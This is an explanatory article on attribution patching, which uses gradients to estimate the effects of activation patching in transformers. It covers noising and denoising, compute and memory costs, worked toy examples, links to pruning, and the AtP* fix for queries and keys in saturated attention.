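# Attribution patching: estimating the effects of activation patching from gradients

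## What does activation patching measure, and why can it not be run on every component?

Attribution patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network matter for a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Attribution patching approximates an older method, activation patching, in which researchers replace one internal value of a model with the value from a different input, run the rest of the model again, and measure how the output changes. Activation patching measures a causal effect directly, but each measurement requires a separate run of the model. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects together.

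### The parts of a transformer

Researchers have developed both methods mostly on transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that interpretability researchers still study, this vector has 768 numbers.

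Each token position then carries a vector of that width up through the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back in. A component in an early layer can therefore affect the model's output by many routes, either directly through the sum or through any of the later layers.

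The layers alternate between attention layers and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers move information between token positions. Each has several heads that work in parallel, and at every position a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of a position's query with the key of that position and of each earlier one, which gives a score for each key. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, giving positive attention weights that sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, so queries and keys determine how much it takes from each position, while values determine what information it takes. Finally, it projects the average back to the full width of the residual stream and adds it to the stream.

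An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It expands the residual stream's vector into a longer list of numbers, passes each through a nonlinear function, and projects the list back down. The outputs of the nonlinear function are called neurons. Elhage and colleagues report that there are typically four neurons for every dimension of the stream, which makes 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small.

Before a layer uses the stream, layer normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The model normalises once more after the last layer, then multiplies by a final matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. An activation is any value the model computes while processing a given input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

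### Patching one activation

The standard example is a small language task called indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to study GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. An IOI sentence names two people, repeats one name as the giver of something, and stops before naming the receiver. The right continuation is the name that has appeared only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. Researchers still use the task, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

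Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the method of that name, works with this pair of prompts:

- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to"
- "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to"

The sentence that ends with John giving is the clean prompt, which shows the behaviour under study and has the correct answer "Mary". The other is the corrupted prompt, which supplies the replacement activations and has the answer "John". Some papers call it the noise prompt. Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. Activation patching also needs a metric, a single number computed from the output. Here it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

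Suppose the question is whether one particular head in layer 9 matters at the final word, "to". The procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the metric.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but when the computation reaches the chosen head, overwrite the head's output at the final position with the saved one. The later layers then compute from the altered stream as they normally would.
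4. Record the metric again and subtract the value from step 2.

The result is the patching effect of that head at that position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a study of attribution patching from Google DeepMind, define it in the same way for any component *n* and metric *L*:

> effect(*n*) = *L*(clean run with *n* set to its value on the corrupted prompt) − *L*(clean run)

For example, if the logit difference is 3.5 before the patch and 2.0 after it, the effect is −1.5. The sign depends on the metric. Kramár and colleagues use the negative log probability of the correct token, which rises when a patch lowers that probability, and they rank components by the size of the effect, regardless of sign.

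In his own experiment on this pair of prompts, Nanda copied clean activations into the corrupted run, the reverse of the steps above. He patched the whole residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only patches at the second subject's position had an effect. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final position without passing through any word in between. Patches before the second subject had no effect because the two prompts are identical up to that point, so each patch replaced a value with itself.

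The same reasoning applies to any component that does identical work on both prompts. GPT-2 small must represent that the sentence is English and that a name should come next, but swapping John for Mary changes neither fact, so patching the components responsible has no effect. Activation patching measures a component's contribution to the *difference* between two prompts, so a different corrupted prompt can give a different list of important components. Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* with the name mover heads, three heads that Wang and colleagues had found copying the right name to the output. Patching identified at most one of the three when they corrupted only the second mention of the subject, but almost every variant of the method found all three when they corrupted the first two names instead.

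Setting an activation to zero, an older technique called ablation, needs no second prompt, but it removes everything the component was carrying, relevant or not. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of question, whereas zeroing an activation may disturb all three. Zero may also be a value that the rest of the network never receives in normal use. Zhang and Nanda raise a similar concern about corrupting a prompt by adding random noise to its token vectors. On clean prompts, the name mover heads put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name. Under random noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21, which suggests that the noise broke the mechanism as well as removing the information.

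The result also depends on the metric. The logit difference doesn't change when a head raises the logits of "John" and "Mary" equally, which is usually what a researcher on IOI wants. Wang and colleagues had found two heads that make the right name less likely. Zhang and Nanda detected both with the logit difference but missed one when they used probability. In their corrupted runs the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most, whereas the logit difference has no such floor.

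### Noising and denoising

The four steps above describe noising, which puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component's clean activation is necessary to keep the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Noising and denoising can identify different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit in which a component C depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both. Denoising only one of them does not restore the behaviour, because the other is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough for C, noising only one has no effect, because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the behaviour.

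Both directions take the same amount of compute, but researchers differ on which to prefer. Nanda's post treats sufficiency as much stronger evidence. Kramár and colleagues, including Nanda, nevertheless make noising their default because they had in mind the automated search for circuits (the subnetworks responsible for a behaviour), which usually works by noising more and more of the model. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting the reward models used in training, also noises by default.

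### The cost of patching everything

Activation patching needs only one saved run and one unpatched run per prompt pair, but it needs a separate patched run for each component. Each patched run is a forward pass, meaning one computation through the model from input to output.

The number of forward passes depends on what counts as a component. Kramár and colleagues treat a head's query, key, value and output as four separate components and each MLP neuron as another. They count each one separately at every token position, since a head may matter at the last word but not elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, the 14-token clean prompt above gives 2,016 head outputs and about 516,000 neurons to patch. For the larger, 48-layer GPT-2 XL, Nanda's estimate implies 120,000 forward passes to patch every head's output at every position of a 100-token prompt. Patching every neuron at every position would take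 about 31 million.

Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron components in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At ten forward passes a second, patching every component separately would take more than eight years.

Those passes measure the effects for only one prompt pair, which is rarely enough. Nanda points out that "John" is a more common token than "Mary", and that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", a third of the total difference he was measuring. Averaging over pairs with the names exchanged cancels the bias. Researchers therefore usually want the mean effect over many prompt pairs, which requires a pass for every component on every pair. A reduced version of IOI that Kramár and colleagues built from six names has 120 pairs. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts,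 which was manageable because they patched only whole heads, at all positions together, so 144 heads required 72,000 patched runs of a small model. Patching each neuron of Chinchilla 70B at each position, on 120 pairs of 1,024-token prompts, would require about 324 billion runs.

Researchers don't have to patch every component separately, and Nanda concedes that the comparison with an exhaustive sweep is somewhat unfair. They can first patch each head at all positions and then test individual positions only for the heads that matter, or start with entire layers, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise. This works well when the coarse patches give clear results. But a layer can show little effect because two of its neurons have opposing effects, and a coarse search would then skip that layer.

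### Gradients and the backward pass

Gradients, which are already used to train neural networks, provide information about every activation at once and take less compute than patching each one. The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation is a slope, meaning the change in the metric per unit of change in that activation, for a very small change. If an activation is a vector, its gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the vector.

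A backward pass computes these slopes for the whole network, starting at the metric and working back towards the input. By the chain rule, the slope along a route is the product of the slopes of its steps. Suppose an activation *a* in a toy network feeds a later value *b* = 3*a*, and the metric is *b*². At *a* = 1, *b* is 3 and the metric is 9. The metric's slope with respect to *b* is 2*b* = 6, and the slope of *b* with respect to *a* is 3, so the gradient at *a* is 6 × 3 = 18. When an activation reaches the metric by several routes, as nearly all activations in a residual stream do, the backward pass adds the slopes of all the routes.

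The backward pass reuses the slopes it has computed at one layer to get those at the layer below in one more step, so a single sweep covers every activation in the model. Nanda estimates that this takes about as much compute as two forward passes, however many components there are. In training, developers use the backward pass to find out how to adjust the weights. Attribution patching keeps the weights fixed and uses the slopes with respect to the activations.

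The slope of the metric describes the effect of a tiny change, but a patch makes a change of definite size, so an estimate from the slope can differ from the patch's actual effect. If *a* in the toy network goes from 1 to 1.01, the metric rises by 0.181, close to the 0.18 predicted from the gradient. If a patch moves *a* from 1 to 2, the metric rises from 9 to 36, an effect of 27. Attribution patching multiplies the change in *a* by the gradient, which gives an estimate of 18.

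## How does one backward pass estimate every patching effect?

The estimate of 18 is lower than the true effect because the metric, 9*a*², gets steeper as *a* grows. Attribution patching makes the same kind of estimate for every component of a language model.

### The first-order estimate

With the prompt and the rest of the computation fixed, the metric is a function *M* of the one activation that a patch changes. If *a* is the component's activation in the clean run and *δ* is the change the patch makes (the corrupted activation minus the clean one), the patching effect is *M*(*a* + *δ*) − *M*(*a*).

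A Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function near a point from its derivatives at that point. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use one to split the patching effect into three terms:

> *M*(*a* + *δ*) − *M*(*a*) = ∇*M*(*a*) · *δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* + remainder

The first term is the gradient multiplied by the change. In the second, *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the slopes themselves change as the activation moves. This is the function's curvature. The remainder contains everything of third order and above. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the other two, so for a component *n* and metric *L*:

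> estimate(*n*) = (*n* on the corrupted prompt − *n* on the clean prompt) · ∂*L*/∂*n*, with the gradient from the clean run

The dot is a dot product, because most activations are vectors. Suppose a component's activation has three numbers, which change by 0.5, −0.2 and 0 between the prompts, and the metric's slopes with respect to them are −2, 1 and 10. The estimate is (0.5 × −2) + (−0.2 × 1) + (0 × 10) = −1.2. The third number adds nothing despite its steep slope, because it is the same on both prompts. A component gets a large estimate only if its activation differs between the prompts and the metric is sensitive to that difference.

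That formula is for noising. For denoising, the patch goes into the corrupted run, so the expansion has to start there:

> denoising estimate(*n*) = (*n* on the clean prompt − *n* on the corrupted prompt) · ∂*L*/∂*n*, with the gradient from the corrupted run

Nanda presented the method in this form. The denoising and noising estimates can differ in more than sign, because their slopes come from different runs and may have different values. Nanda adds that the run receiving the patch should be sensible, but the replacement activations can be almost anything, including zeros or averages over many prompts.

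The direction of patching can also affect accuracy. On indirect object identification, Kramár and colleagues found that AtP*, their corrected version of attribution patching, estimated denoising effects notably less accurately than noising effects. They had no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

### Why one backward pass is enough

Notation from Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, makes it clear why all the estimates can come from the same pass. Give each of the model's *N* components a number *t* that sets how much of its patch to apply. At *t* = 0 the component gets no patch, at *t* = 1 it gets the full change, and at *t* = 0.5 it gets half. The metric is then a function *F* of all *N* numbers, and the clean run is the point where all of them are zero. For component *i*:

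> true effect = *F*(*tᵢ* = 1, all others 0) − *F*(all 0)
>
> estimate = ∂*F*/∂*tᵢ* at the point where all are 0

Activation patching finds the true effects by evaluating *F* at *N* points besides the clean run, and each point takes a separate run of the model. The *N* slopes are all taken at the clean run, so together they make up the gradient of *F* there. One backward pass computes that whole gradient.

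Each slope accounts for the way later components depend on earlier ones. When *t* rises for a head in layer 3, the later layers respond as they do in a patched run, so the slope for that head includes its effects through layers 4 and above. The slope for a head in layer 9 covers only what happens after layer 9.

In pseudocode, the noising version is:

```
clean_acts, metric = run(model, clean_prompt)        # forward pass 1
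corrupted_acts     = run(model, corrupted_prompt)    # forward pass 2
grads              = backward(metric, clean_acts)    # one backward pass

for name in clean_acts:
    change         = corrupted_acts[name] - clean_acts[name]
    products[name] = change * grads[name]            # elementwise

estimate(component) = sum of the component's entries in products
```

For denoising, the backward pass starts from the metric on the corrupted prompt, and the subtraction goes the other way.

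Nanda's code also stores the elementwise products and sums them only when someone asks for a particular estimate. For the head outputs of one layer, for example, the products form an array with axes for heads, token positions and vector components. Summing over the last axis gives an estimate for every head at every position, and summing over positions as well gives one estimate per head. Neither sum requires another run of the model.

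### Compute and memory

Activation patching takes 120,000 forward passes to test every head output in GPT-2 XL, one for each of the 25 heads in each of 48 layers at each of 100 token positions. Attribution patching replaces them with two forward passes and one backward pass, which together use about as much compute as four forward passes, a 30,000-fold reduction.

The number of passes stays at four when the components get smaller and more numerous. For the model's 307,200 neurons at 100 positions, attribution patching needs nearly 8 million times fewer passes than activation patching. At ten forward passes a second, an exhaustive sweep of Chinchilla 70B would take more than eight years, while attribution patching would take less than half a second for a prompt pair.

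The elementwise products add little computation. Scoring every neuron of GPT-2 XL on the 100-token prompt takes about 31 million multiplications, while one forward pass takes roughly 150 billion, because the model uses nearly all of its approximately 1.5 billion weights for every token.

Most researchers will want true effects for the components that look important. Kramár and colleagues run activation patching on one component at a time, starting with the largest estimate, a step they call verification. Verifying the top 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 120,000 head outputs would bring the total to 1,004 forward passes, about 120 times fewer than a full sweep.

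Attribution patching uses more memory than activation patching. In GPT-2 XL, whose residual stream is 1,600 numbers wide, scoring every query, key, value, head output and neuron involves 12,800 numbers per layer at each position, or about 61 million for the 100-token prompt. The pseudocode holds three sets of these numbers (clean activations, corrupted activations and gradients), which take up about 740 megabytes at four bytes per number. For the neurons of Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, the three sets would take about 32 gigabytes.

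The backward pass also requires storing intermediate values from the forward pass. Activation patching only has to store the corrupted activations, and its patched runs can discard everything else as they go. A program can reduce the extra memory by computing each layer's products as soon as the backward pass reaches that layer, then deleting the gradients.

Most of this storage grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, but the storage for attention weights grows with the square of the length, because each head has one weight for every pair of positions. GPT-2 XL has 12 million attention weights on a 100-token prompt and 1.2 billion on a 1,000-token prompt, so scoring them individually takes a lot of memory on long prompts.

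### A worked example

A model with two components illustrates where the estimate is exact and where it is wrong. Let the metric be 3*a* + *b*², with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 on the clean prompt and *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 on the corrupted prompt. The metric is 7 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. Its slope with respect to *a* is 3 everywhere. Its slope with respect to *b* is 2*b*, which is 4 in the clean run and 2 in the corrupted run.

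| Patch | Change | Slope | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising *a* | −1 | 3 | −3 | 4 − 7 = −3 |
| Noising *b* | −1 | 4 | −4 | 4 − 7 = −3 |
| Denoising *a* | +1 | 3 | +3 | 4 − 1 = +3 |
| Denoising *b* | +1 | 2 | +2 | 4 − 1 = +3 |

The estimates for *a* are exact because the metric is linear in *a*. For *b*, the noising estimate is too large in magnitude and the denoising estimate is too small. As a result, *b* ranks first by the noising estimate and *a* ranks first by the denoising estimate, even though their true effects are equal.

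The error equals the curvature term that attribution patching drops. The second derivative of *b*² is 2, so the term is ½ × 2 × (change)², which equals 1 for a change of +1 or −1. Adding 1 to the noising estimate of −4 gives −3, and adding 1 to the denoising estimate of +2 gives +3. This leaves no remainder because all derivatives of a quadratic above the second are zero. In a real model the remainder is rarely zero, but methods that add second-order terms or take gradients at several points recover some of what the first-order estimate leaves out.

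The curvature term contains the square of the change, so it shrinks faster than the effect as the change gets smaller. If noising moved *b* only halfway, from 2 to 1.5, the estimate would be −2 and the true effect −1.75. The error would fall from 1 to 0.25, while the effect would fall by less than half.

The error also depends on which value the researcher patches. Suppose the toy network computes *b*² as a separate value *c*, so the metric is 3*a* + *c*. Patching *c* from 4 to 1 changes the metric by −3, the same as patching *b* from 2 to 1. The slope with respect to *c* is 1, so the estimate is also −3. For the same reason, Kramár and colleagues use each neuron's value after the nonlinear function when they score neurons. This choice doesn't change the effect of activation patching, but it makes the metric closer to linear in the patched value.

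Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found an error like the noising one in a real model. They scored edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. For one edge with an unusually large estimate, they moved the activation from its clean value to its corrupted value in small steps. The effect grew quickly at first and then more slowly, so extending the starting slope in a straight line overestimated the true effect.

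They also suggest that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are, because the best-fit line between estimates and true effects had a slope of 0.531. This is less convincing, since the slope may reflect scatter more than a consistent overestimate. The fit was weak, with an *R*² of 0.27, or a correlation of about 0.52. A least-squares line through two sets of scores with that correlation and the same spread would have a slope of 0.52 even if neither set was larger on average.

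### Adding estimates together

Each estimate is a sum of products, so researchers can add estimates together or split them into parts. A head's estimate across all positions is the sum of its estimates at each position. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the layer's estimate is the sum of its heads' estimates. Likewise, the estimates for the neurons in an MLP layer sum to the estimate for that layer's output. Researchers can use the same stored products to find which heads or neurons account for a layer's estimate, and then which positions account for the estimate of each head or neuron.

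Additivity fails for components in different layers. Suppose an early component *x* is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. A later component *y* computes 2*x*, and the metric is *x* + *y*, which is 3 in the clean run. The slope of the metric with respect to *x* is 1 + 2 = 3, because *x* affects the metric both directly and through *y*. Patching *x* lowers it by 1, so its estimated effect is −3. Patching *y* lowers it by 2, and its slope is 1, so its estimated effect is −2. Both estimates are exact because the example is linear. Patching *x* and *y* together takes the metric from 3 to 0, an effect of −3, but the estimates sum to −5 because the effect of *x* through *y* is included in both.

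The effects of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 overlap in the same way, and so do the effects of a single head's parts. A head's output depends on its queries, keys and values, so adding the estimates for all four would count some of the same effect more than once.

Estimating the effects of edges, the connections between components, avoids the double counting. The residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, so Nanda can estimate the effect of each connection separately by multiplying the change in each output by the gradient at a later component's input. These estimates add up to the estimate for the whole input, even though the earlier components are in different layers, because each estimate counts only the direct route into the later component.

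The estimated effect of patching several components together is the sum of their individual estimates, but true effects don't always add this way, even within one layer. Suppose the metric is *a* × *b*, and both components are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Noising either one has a true effect of −1, which attribution patching estimates exactly. The estimates sum to −2, but noising both changes the metric from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. In the denoising direction, each slope in the corrupted run is zero because the other component is zero. The individual estimates and true effects are therefore all 0, but restoring both components together raises the metric by 1.

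Here attribution patching misses the interaction between *a* and *b*, and so does activation patching when it changes one component at a time. For both methods, Nanda suggests choosing prompts that differ in a single feature, or patching several components together. If a researcher already knows that *a* matters, they can patch *a* into the corrupted run first and compute the gradient there. The gradient with respect to *b* is then 1, and the estimate for *b* is correct.

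### Averaging over many prompts

When researchers average over many prompt pairs, a component's effects can differ in sign from pair to pair. For example, a head that always raises the logit of "John" helps when "John" is the right answer and hurts when it is wrong.

Kramár and colleagues define a component's importance as the absolute value of its mean effect. Their estimate, however, takes the absolute value for each prompt pair first and averages afterwards:

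> importance(*n*) = | mean of the true effects |
>
> estimated importance(*n*) = mean of | estimates |

They use this order for both plain attribution patching and AtP*, and note that Syed and colleagues did something similar. It is meant to avoid false negatives, which are components with a large true effect but a small estimate. Suppose a component's true effects on two prompt pairs are +4 and −3, with a mean of +0.5. If the estimates are +3.2 and −3.2, each is within 20% of the true value, but their mean is zero. The component would be at the bottom of the ranking, so verification would never reach it. Taking absolute values before averaging gives it a score of 3.2.

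That score is far above the true importance of 0.5, and it would be too high even if both estimates were exact. Kramár and colleagues accept such overestimates because verification can correct them with some extra forward passes, whereas a false negative goes undetected unless someone patches every component. They measured cancellation among the true effects on their reduced IOI set and report that it is frequent, but they did not test how many false negatives their order of averaging prevents.

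Taking absolute values also means that the scores of a layer's heads no longer sum to the layer's score, so researchers need the signed estimates to split a score into parts.

### Origins in pruning

The same first-order approximation was already used in pruning, which makes a network smaller or faster by removing parts that contribute little. Kramár and colleagues trace it to work by Figurnov and colleagues in 2016 on speeding up image networks by skipping redundant computations. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, found it too slow to remove each unit in turn and measure the change in the loss (the error that training reduces), a problem much like that of activation patching. They instead approximated the change with a first-degree Taylor polynomial.

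Removing a unit sets its activation to zero. Zero then replaces the corrupted activation in the attribution patching formula, so the change is 0 − *a* and the size of the estimate is |*a* · gradient|. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) uses this formula, averaged over a dataset, to score attention heads in a language model with 66 billion parameters. It credits the score to Molchanov and colleagues and to *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019). One forward and one backward pass give the scores for all the heads, because there is no corrupted prompt that would need a second forward pass.

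A pruning score is meant to show which parts a network can do without in general, so Michel and colleagues checked whether the same heads mattered on different data. They removed heads from a translation model and the language model BERT, and in both models, the effects on two datasets had a correlation above 0.5. Attribution patching replaces the zero used in pruning with an activation from a chosen prompt, so its score describes one particular difference between two inputs.

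Nanda began this work at Anthropic in February and March 2022, after Chris Olah of the interpretability team suggested looking at gradient-based approximations. He finished the write-up after leaving the company and describes the project as incomplete. He knew of earlier methods that used gradients to score a model's internal activations, but of none that used them to approximate patching between two similar prompts. His post also includes a version for attention weights that needs no corrupted prompt. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, the same calculation as the pruning score. He calls this version "janky" but likes it because it works on any text where a head does something interesting.

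The post presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test with activation patching or stricter methods. Nanda argues that false negatives matter much more for this purpose than false positives or errors in effect size. He also argues that the method mostly fails where activation patching fails too. For example, both methods give zero for interactions such as *a* × *b* in the denoising direction. An exception is when a component feeds a saturated softmax, whose gradient is nearly zero at the clean activation. Activation patching can measure a large effect there, while attribution patching estimates almost none.

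## Why does attribution patching miss queries and keys in saturated attention?

A head's softmax is saturated when one key takes nearly all the attention. Small changes in the scores then have almost no effect on the attention weights, although a large enough change would move attention to another token. Attribution patching can therefore give a query or key an estimate near zero even if patching it completely redirects the head's attention.

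### The slope of an attention weight

A query or key affects the rest of the model only through its head's attention weights. A key's score is its dot product with the query, divided by the square root of their length. If a key has the score *s*, softmax gives it the weight

> *p* = exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + *R*)

where *R* is the sum of exp(score) over the other keys. When only this one key changes, *R* stays the same. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*s*) gives

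> *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s* − log *R*)))

As Nanda points out in his post, this is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the score increases. Its slope is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 and approaches zero as the weight nears 0 or 1.

Suppose a key has a weight of 0.999 in the clean run, and the corrupted key lowers its score by 10. The log-odds of the weight, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), equal *s* − log *R*, so they also fall by 10, from 6.91 to −3.09. The weight therefore falls to about 0.043, a change of −0.956. The slope at the clean weight is 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.000999, so the linear estimate of the change is −0.010, about 96 times too small.

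The size of the error depends heavily on the starting weight:

| Clean weight | Change in score | True change in weight | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | −10 | −0.956 | −0.010 |
| 0.99 | −10 | −0.986 | −0.099 |
| 0.9 | −10 | −0.900 | −0.900 |
| 0.001 | +10 | +0.956 | +0.010 |
| 0.3 | +1.69 | +0.400 | +0.356 |
| 0.5 | +10 | +0.500 | +2.500 |

The exact match at 0.9 is a coincidence. On the way down from 0.9, the curve first gets steeper than the starting slope and then flattens out, and the errors from these two parts cancel.

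A clean weight of 0.001 gives the same error as 0.999, because the curve is symmetrical. In this case the head gives the token almost no attention in the clean run, but would give it almost all of its attention with the corrupted key. Nanda expects the approximation to work well for moderate changes. When a weight rises from 0.3 to 0.7, for example, the estimate is 11% too low.

In the last row, the weight starts in the steep part of the curve and ends in the flat part, so the estimate is five times too large. Verification can correct an overestimate like this one.

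Denoising the first key in the table would raise the score by 10, starting from a weight of 0.043, where the slope is 0.0415. The estimate would be +0.415, a little less than half the true change of +0.956.

Adding the curvature term of the Taylor expansion does not help much, because the sigmoid has very little curvature at 0.999. The term changes the estimate from −0.010 to −0.060, which is still 16 times too small.

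### From the attention weight to the estimate

The small slope carries over to the estimate for the key. If *g* is the slope of the metric with respect to the key's attention weight, and *ḡ* is the average of the same slope over the other keys, in proportion to their weights, then

> slope of the metric with respect to the score = *p*(1 − *p*) × (*g* − *ḡ*)

The difference *g* − *ḡ* measures how much the metric gains when the head moves attention from the other tokens to this one. It can be large, but in a saturated head the backward pass multiplies it by a number close to zero. The estimate for the key sums these small contributions from every position that attends to it.

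A patched query changes all the scores at its position, so the weights no longer follow a single sigmoid. The slope of one key's weight with respect to another key's score is minus the product of their weights. If one key has a weight of 0.999, the others share 0.001, so each of these products is at most 0.001. The gradient on the query is therefore also close to zero.

For example, suppose a head attends over two tokens, with scores of 7 and 0 under the clean query and 0 and 7 under the corrupted query. The first token's weight falls from 0.999 to 0.001, and the second token's weight rises by the same amount. If the slopes of the metric with respect to the two weights are 3 and 1, this change lowers the metric by about 2.0, but attribution patching estimates a fall of 0.025.

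### Evidence from Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues found this problem in the open language model Pythia-12B. Their clean prompt gives the city as Barcelona and ends with "Country:", so the right continuation is "Spain". The corrupted prompt replaces Barcelona with Beijing. They measured the true effect of patching each query, key, value and head output at each token position, then compared the ranking by true effect with the ranking by attribution patching. Attribution patching ranked many components with large true effects far too low, especially queries and keys.

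They also recorded the largest change that each query or key patch made to any attention weight. Many of the false negatives made large changes, as expected from saturation. This alone is fairly weak evidence of saturation, because a query or key can only have a large true effect if it changes the attention weights.

Recomputing the softmax for each patch, while leaving the rest of the approximation alone, gives stronger evidence. This removed many of the false negatives, and on this prompt pair it accounted for most of the improvement that Kramár and colleagues got from their two corrections together. The softmax must therefore have caused many of the false negatives, but the comparison of ranks doesn't show how many came from saturation and how many from milder curvature in the softmax.

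Nanda found that attribution patching approximated query and key effects well on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The attention weights in that circuit may explain the difference. Zhang and Nanda measured an average weight of 0.58 for the name mover heads, and at that weight the slope is 0.24, close to its maximum. Weights on individual prompts could still be saturated, and the two experiments also used different metrics and patching directions. But the explanation fits Nanda's prediction that the method would fail on circuits with a few crucial attention weights very close to zero or one.

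### The QK fix for queries

The QK fix, which Kramár and colleagues introduced as part of AtP*, recomputes the attention softmax exactly for each patch and keeps the linear approximation for everything after it. For a query, the corrected estimate is

> estimate(query) = sum over keys of (patched weight − clean weight) × ∂*L*/∂(weight)

The procedure takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save every head's queries.
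2. Run it on the clean prompt and save the keys and attention weights. The backward pass from the metric gives the slope with respect to each attention weight.
3. In each head, take the dot products of the corrupted queries with the clean keys, scale them as usual, and apply softmax to get the patched weights.
4. Subtract the clean weights, multiply each difference by the slope for that weight, and add up the products for each query.

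In the two-token example, the weights change by −0.998 and +0.998. Multiplying these changes by their slopes of 3 and 1 and adding the results gives an estimate of −2.0, which matches the effect of the change in attention.

Step 3 inserts all of a head's corrupted queries at once, but it still gives the right weights for patching each one separately, because the head computes each position's attention weights from that position's own query. For example, the corrupted query at position 9 doesn't affect the head's weights at position 10. A single recomputation therefore covers every query in the head, and it takes about as much compute as the attention calculation in an ordinary forward pass.

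### The QK fix for keys

Keys are harder to handle than queries because several positions use each one. The key at position 4 contributes a score at position 4 and at every later position, so changing it means recomputing all the attention weights at each of those positions. Substituting all the corrupted keys together would give the weights for patching every key at once, rather than for patching each key separately.

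The direct method replaces one key at a time with its corrupted version, recomputes the softmax at every position that attends to it, multiplies each change in attention weight by the gradient with respect to that weight, and sums the results over those positions. A prompt of *T* tokens has *T* keys, up to *T* positions that use each key, and up to *T* weights at each position, so the compute grows with *T*³. At 1,024 tokens, *T*³ is about 1.07 billion per head, compared with 1.05 million for *T*².

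Kramár and colleagues reduce this to *T*² with an algorithm that uses two properties of softmax. The algorithm first computes the dot product of every corrupted key with every clean query. Each result is the patched score for one query-key pair, and patching only that key changes no other score at the query's position.

The log-odds of the key's weight then change by exactly as much as its score. Adding the change in score to the clean log-odds and applying the sigmoid gives the key's patched weight, without recomputing the whole softmax.

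The other keys at that position keep their proportions, because softmax divides their unchanged exponentials by a new total. If the patched key's weight goes from *p* to *p′*, every other weight is multiplied by (1 − *p′*) / (1 − *p*). The algorithm therefore doesn't have to compute the other weights individually. If *b* is the average of the metric's slopes over all the keys, using the clean attention weights, the contribution from this position is

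> (*p′* − *p*) / (1 − *p*) × (*g* − *b*)

The value of *b* is the same for every key the researcher might patch at this position, so the algorithm computes it once. Each query-key pair then needs only a fixed number of operations.

For example, a head might have three keys with clean weights of 0.999, 0.0008 and 0.0002. The slopes of the metric with respect to these weights are 3, 1 and 2, and the patch lowers the first key's score by 10.

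- The first weight falls to 0.0434, which leaves 0.9566 for the other two keys.
- They still share it in the ratio 4 to 1, so their weights become 0.7653 and 0.1913.
- Multiplying all three changes by their slopes gives −2.867 + 0.764 + 0.382 = −1.72.

The shortcut gives the same result without computing the other two weights. The average slope *b* is 2.9982 and the first factor is −0.9556 / 0.001 = −955.6, so the result is −955.6 × (3 − 2.9982) = −1.72. Plain attribution patching gives −0.018.

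In pseudocode, for one head:

```
new_scores = clean_queries @ corrupted_keys.T / sqrt(key_length)

for each query q:
    b = sum(weights[q] * slopes[q])
    for each key t that q can attend to:
        change      = new_scores[q, t] - clean_scores[q, t]
        p           = weights[q, t]
        p_new       = sigmoid(log_odds(p) + change)
        estimate[t] += (p_new - p) / (1 - p) * (slopes[q, t] - b)
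```

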